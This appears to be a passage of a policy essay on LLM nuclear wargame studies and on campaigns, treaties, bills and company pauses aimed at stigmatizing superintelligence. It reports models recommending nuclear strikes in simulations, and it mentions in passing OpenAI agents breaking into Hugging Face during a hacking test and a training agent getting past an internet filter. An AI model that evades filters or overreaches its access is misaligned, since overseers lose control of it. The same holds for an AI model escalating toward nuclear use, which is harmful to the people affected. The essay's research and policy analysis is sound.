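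At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. (King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* uses the 95 per cent figure for nuclear threats, and Payne also gives that figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.) All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side used tactical weapons, the other de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time.

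| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened all-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Even then it tried to limit the strikes to military targets. Payne suspects that its developer's safety training had made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance, but he acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside the company.

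He offers several explanations for the frequent nuclear use. The models may lack the fear that restrained leaders such as Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. They may also have learned from Cold War writings that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. They seemed to recognize a boundary, but placed it at total annihilation instead of the first nuclear explosion. The human taboo may also be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has tested it hard enough. Tong Zhao of Princeton, whom Jacobs quotes in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, suggests instead that models may not understand stakes as people do.

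The experiment is weak evidence of how AI would behave in a real crisis. Payne himself says that 21 games are few, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that his study had not been peer-reviewed. More seriously, the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also told the models what kind of leader to play, and one of the two leaders was unpredictable and tolerated high risks. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how he designed and interpreted the accident rule, which produced two of the three all-out wars.

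No people played the same game as the models, so the results cannot show that the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than humans would have been. Human players were reluctant to use them in the Cold War games that Reid Pauly studied, but those games had different rules. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO wargame, says that states played by AI can behave too rationally, with too little of the psychology and politics that influence real leaders.

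### Later experiments

Newer studies have more mixed results. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, by Dustin League and William Dawson (2026), describes a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation because of Payne's work, but the countries at first staged nuclear demonstrations without going to war. League and Dawson then raised the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

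Jensen and colleagues ran the largest test, putting 151 scenarios written by experts to eight models. They varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the models recommended threatening nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues consider the rarity of nuclear use consistent with the taboo, but they worry that tools that suggest threats this often could make them seem normal.

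Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from what each study counted. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 32 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 48 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap may reflect Payne's rewards for escalation, or the pressure of a crisis that develops over many turns. The larger study used standalone multiple-choice questions, and no human experts answered them for comparison.

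The answers were also unstable. When a model was asked the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent of cases the model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs but not in others. Models recommended one of the two nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real policy differences between the countries.

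Rian Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that restraint could depend on language. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike always won and carried no risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Five of the other models recommended a strike in most runs regardless of language.

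In another test with English instructions, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. In the 30 English runs where the strike was unnecessary, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 that used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent cannot tell whether the moral reasoning caused the restraint.

The models in these studies sometimes behave as if they shared the nuclear taboo, but their behavior changes with the language, the country and the rules of the game. A person who had internalized the taboo would not drop it when switching from Japanese to English. None of the studies asked a model to help build a forbidden AI system, which would more directly test whether AI agents could replace the people who might have refused.

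## Attempts to make superintelligence taboo

AI researchers would be more likely to refuse to build superintelligence if the people around them thought it was wrong. Since 2023, writers, campaigners and some politicians have tried to create that disapproval, and a few companies have slowed their own work.

### Miller's argument for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that public disgust could slow AI more than the strictest laws could. He was writing for a contest on when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. He thought forecasters focused on technical difficulty and assumed that the field would keep attracting money and talent. An angry public could cut off both, and he thought a backlash strong enough to do so was fairly likely by 2043.

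Novels and films had already made people afraid of AI, so he thought the backlash only needed harms that connected this fear to real products. He expected unemployment to do this within about 5 to 20 years, as lawyers, accountants and programmers lost their jobs and had time to organize. He also expected sexual products, such as fake pornography of real people, to disgust both religious conservatives and feminists, and terrorists, stalkers and hackers to use AI to kill.

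Partners, parents and landlords would then shun researchers, many of whom would leave for cybersecurity or computer games. Miller thought researchers would be easy to shame because they were used to admiration. Investors would sell their shares in any company with an AI division, and suppliers of chips, office space and legal services would stop serving it. Politicians would find it much easier to ban AGI research once the public thought it evil.

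Miller also argued that a lasting ban would not require a police state, because people who thought AGI evil would watch their own friends, colleagues and neighbors and report anyone who worked on it. This would cost far less than Bostrom's surveillance collars, but it could be just as oppressive for the people under suspicion. It would also miss a lot of AGI work, since a neighbor can't tell an AI experiment from any other work on a computer.

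### How his forecast compares with events

Fear for jobs has spread even without mass unemployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which about eight in ten American adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority.

People outraged by sexual uses of AI have mostly objected to particular products. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users made sexualized images of real people with it. Both restored access within weeks. One of Miller's readers had predicted something like this, arguing that AI has so many respectable uses that people would blame the makers of an offensive product instead of AI in general.

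Miller expected deliberate misuse to cause more outrage than engineers' mistakes. But in one of the most widely reported incidents of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

Investors have done the opposite of what he predicted. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history.

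Reputation does influence where researchers work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Miller expected conscience to move researchers out of the field, but if Amodei's account is right, it is moving them from one AI company to another.

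Local opposition to data centers is the nearest thing to a withdrawal by suppliers. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that roughly 45 measures on data centers appeared on local ballots in the American elections of November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These votes may make it harder for AI companies to find sites, but a company could win back many of the voters by paying for its own power.

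Miller's forecast runs to 2043, so it could still come true. By late 2026 the public had become much more worried, as he expected, but that worry had not cut off the industry's money or staff.

### A research ban backed by police

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give the law a larger role. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they propose making it illegal to publish better AI algorithms. They point out that a single 2017 paper made it practical to train today's language models on specialized chips. If further papers made it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary computers, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to be much more onerous and would fail sooner.

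They expect a ban on publication to deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations, with police and intelligence agencies handling the rest. They add that research would slow further if people widely understood that it might kill everyone. That belief would therefore leave fewer offenders for the police to deal with.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that 99.9 per cent of people would be deterred. If 10,000 people had the necessary skills, that would leave ten undeterred. If police had an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the ten, they would stop them all only 35 per cent of the time. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all ten, they would need a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one. A single failure would usually be less serious than these figures suggest, because the offender would publish an algorithm that someone would still have to use. But Yudkowsky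 and Soares say nobody knows whether AI is one breakthrough or five away from being able to improve itself.

### The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that the United States and China would lead. States would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need no approval.

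These limits would not last without restrictions on research. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, an unmonitored training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations could match what a run of 10<sup>24</sup> achieves today after about four years. At Anson Ho's tenfold rate, it would take two. Progress can also come in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, introduced in 2017, cut the computation required about sevenfold by itself.

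The treaty would therefore restrict research that brings AI closer to superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. MIRI's *Summary* lists as examples more efficient AI chips, training spread over scattered computers, and methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for general-purpose systems. An international body could require review of a topic or ban it. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain legal.

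Scher and colleagues think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview these researchers, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If a company used an unfamiliar and much better method, that would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. This verification would be targeted, but intrusive for the researchers involved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse such powers, but consider a race to superintelligence a greater danger to freedom.

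Whistleblowers would need some conviction, since they would risk their careers to report a colleague. Leaders would need much more, because the treaty depends on their fearing superintelligence enough to give up an advantage over rivals. Most researchers could comply purely out of fear of punishment. For states that are not persuaded, the draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. A state leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to keep it from retaining the means to build superintelligence.

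### Statements, bills and polls

The Future of Life Institute, an American organization that campaigns on risks from AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Their support matters to a norm out of proportion to their number, because they are the people who would have to refuse the work.

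By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would first pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. It would also ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

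Both versions of the bill are still in committee. The day after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban to top the party's agenda. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" (Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). The new majority could pass the bill, but President Trump could veto it.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a weaker rule on 30 November, calling on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He wants the G20 to agree to this when Britain chairs the group in 2027. His government's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s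 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Almost anyone can accept Burnham's principle, because no company admits to planning to lose control. For the same reason, the principle is hard to enforce. It could still matter later, as the 1899 promise not to use gas shells did.

Polls show broad support for slowing AI down and less for stopping it.

| Poll, autumn 2026 | Result among Americans |
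|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University | 30% want a pause until developers can show AI is safe, 47% a slower pace, 14% the present pace, 5% a faster one |
| Poll on the Sanders and Casar bill | 68% of voters support it |

The Quinnipiac figures come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and the last row comes from *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), a report on the progressive news site Common Dreams. Question wording clearly matters, since more than twice as many people supported the bill, which includes a pause, as chose a pause over a slowdown.

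In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent also said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI. Since 77 per cent wanted a pause or a slowdown, at least 46 per cent must have held both views. People who want to slow down and keep competing are weighing risks against benefits, which they would not do under a taboo. The polls also measure what people want the government to do, not whether they would think less of a friend who took a job at an AI company, which would be better evidence of a norm.

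Disapproval also divides partly along party lines. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If Republicans came to see the norm as a Democratic cause, many might reject it for that reason alone.

### What the companies have promised

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. He wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to make it do what its developers intend more reliably. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, and he wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and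 undesirable".

A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. Companies could relax these limits as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

| Commitment | What it restrains | When it ends |
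|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of September 2026 | Training and evaluating its most capable models | When OpenAI is confident in its new safeguards |
| Anthropic's delay of November 2026 | Pretraining its next model | In January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to make successors more capable | After 14 days |
| A taboo on superintelligence | Building it at all | At no set time |

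OpenAI's pause came after an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI meant to resume once it had fixed the problem, much as an airline may ground its planes after a crash without thinking that flying is wrong. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence comes closest to a moral refusal. But it rules out only a superintelligence that escapes human control, and OpenAI itself would judge whether its system did.

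Other promises depend on what rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company bound by a taboo would refuse to proceed even when it was behind. Anthropic later pledged to slow down if every rival did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says the company would never have to keep that pledge because at least one rival would never slow down.

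That criticism is too sweeping if it covers all conditional promises. Social norms are conditional by Cristina Bicchieri's definition, so a norm can begin with companies that each want to slow down if the rest do. Those companies would need some way to check on one another. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

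Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month, which makes the delay more believable. It kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. UA.News reports that smaller research projects have continued and that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security. Anthropic seems to have given something up by delaying, but it is far from refusing to build.

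Competitors have not followed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November. On 1 December Jeff Bezos announced a large Amazon model that anyone can download and modify.

### How far the norm has come

Campaigners for a norm against developing superintelligence have won over many scientists, some politicians and much of the public, which places the norm in the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle. The second stage, in which the norm spreads rapidly among states, has not begun, since no state is known to have banned such development.

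The American government officially opposes such limits. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Trump has preferred voluntary promises by the companies and has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that he also decided AI had a branding problem and renamed it "Super Intelligence", giving a favorable meaning to the term that campaigners are trying to stigmatize.

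### Objections to stigmatizing the work

Stigma might drive out the most scrupulous researchers and leave the work to less scrupulous ones. Miller himself observed that people who stay in stigmatized fields tend to be disagreeable and hard to shame. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some people in the industry already say humanity should die and give way to AI. Amodei makes a related argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

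Joseph Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example that shows when this objection holds. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its less careful rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A stigma that stops only the careful country raises the risk from 50 to 60 per cent, while one that stops both lowers it to 10 per cent. The harm from a one-sided stigma is therefore much smaller than the benefit of a shared one. The numbers are only illustrative, and someone who thought the careful country had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction would have little reason to stop it.

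Researchers might also continue in secret. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some underground networks but think these would make slow progress without academic funding or corporate money. A secret government program would have both, and Scher and colleagues count such programs among the main threats to their treaty. Stigma could make secret programs harder to detect if companies that now publish their safety incidents began to hide those incidents, but it could also give more employees a reason to report what they saw.

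A broad stigma could also block useful work. After Ansari called for a ban, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save his life. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the same website, that people could keep today's chatbots and that governments could exempt medical AI, as long as it did not become dangerously general.

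Such exemptions are easier to write into a law than to instill in people. Miller expected disgust to spread from AI laboratories to their banks and landlords, and disgust that spreads that easily would probably also reach a hospital's diagnostic software. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the United States destroyed its nuclear power industry with excessive regulation and that drug regulators cause more deaths by delaying good medicines than they prevent. They want governments to restrain superintelligence much more strictly than most technologies, but an angry public may not make that distinction.

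A taboo could also outlast the danger. Scher and colleagues would let states lift their restrictions once certain conditions were met, such as a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods work. Governments can repeal a treaty at that point, but people who have learned to find the work disgusting may not change their minds at the same time. Each year of needless delay could then mean the deaths of people whom a safe superintelligence would have cured. Supporters of a ban can reply that a society can recover from a delay but not from extinction. This argument is strong while the danger is serious but weakens as evidence of safety accumulates.

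### Critics who think the danger is misdescribed

Amodei thinks the risk from building AI depends on how developers train and test their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the stigma should attach to carelessness rather than to building superintelligence at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this view of the risk without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. The disagreement affects which norm people would support, since those who think careful developers can build superintelligence safely would favor licensing developers, and only those who think nobody can would favor a taboo.

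Other critics doubt that superintelligence is a clear enough idea to prohibit. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) argues that nobody has justified treating intelligence as a quantity. He notes that two AI researchers once collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. His criticism applies most directly to OpenAI's proposed limits. The company wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But better text prediction would not necessarily make a model more dangerous, and new tools could add dangers that perplexity does not measure. The Sanders and Casar bill partly avoids this problem by also banning systems that could disempower humanity, however intelligent they are. But a regulator would have to judge whether a system could do that before anyone had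 seen such a system act.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They would rather strengthen society's defenses than try to keep AI out of most people's hands, which they think would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that some AI-assisted attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may stay much cheaper than any defense, and that attackers could do great harm before defenders catch up.

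AI researchers disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents thought the chance was lower. Chemists who refuse to make nerve gas have no such disagreement about whether it kills people. An AI researcher who thinks the danger is remote can work on superintelligence with a clear conscience, and may believe that stopping would do more harm.
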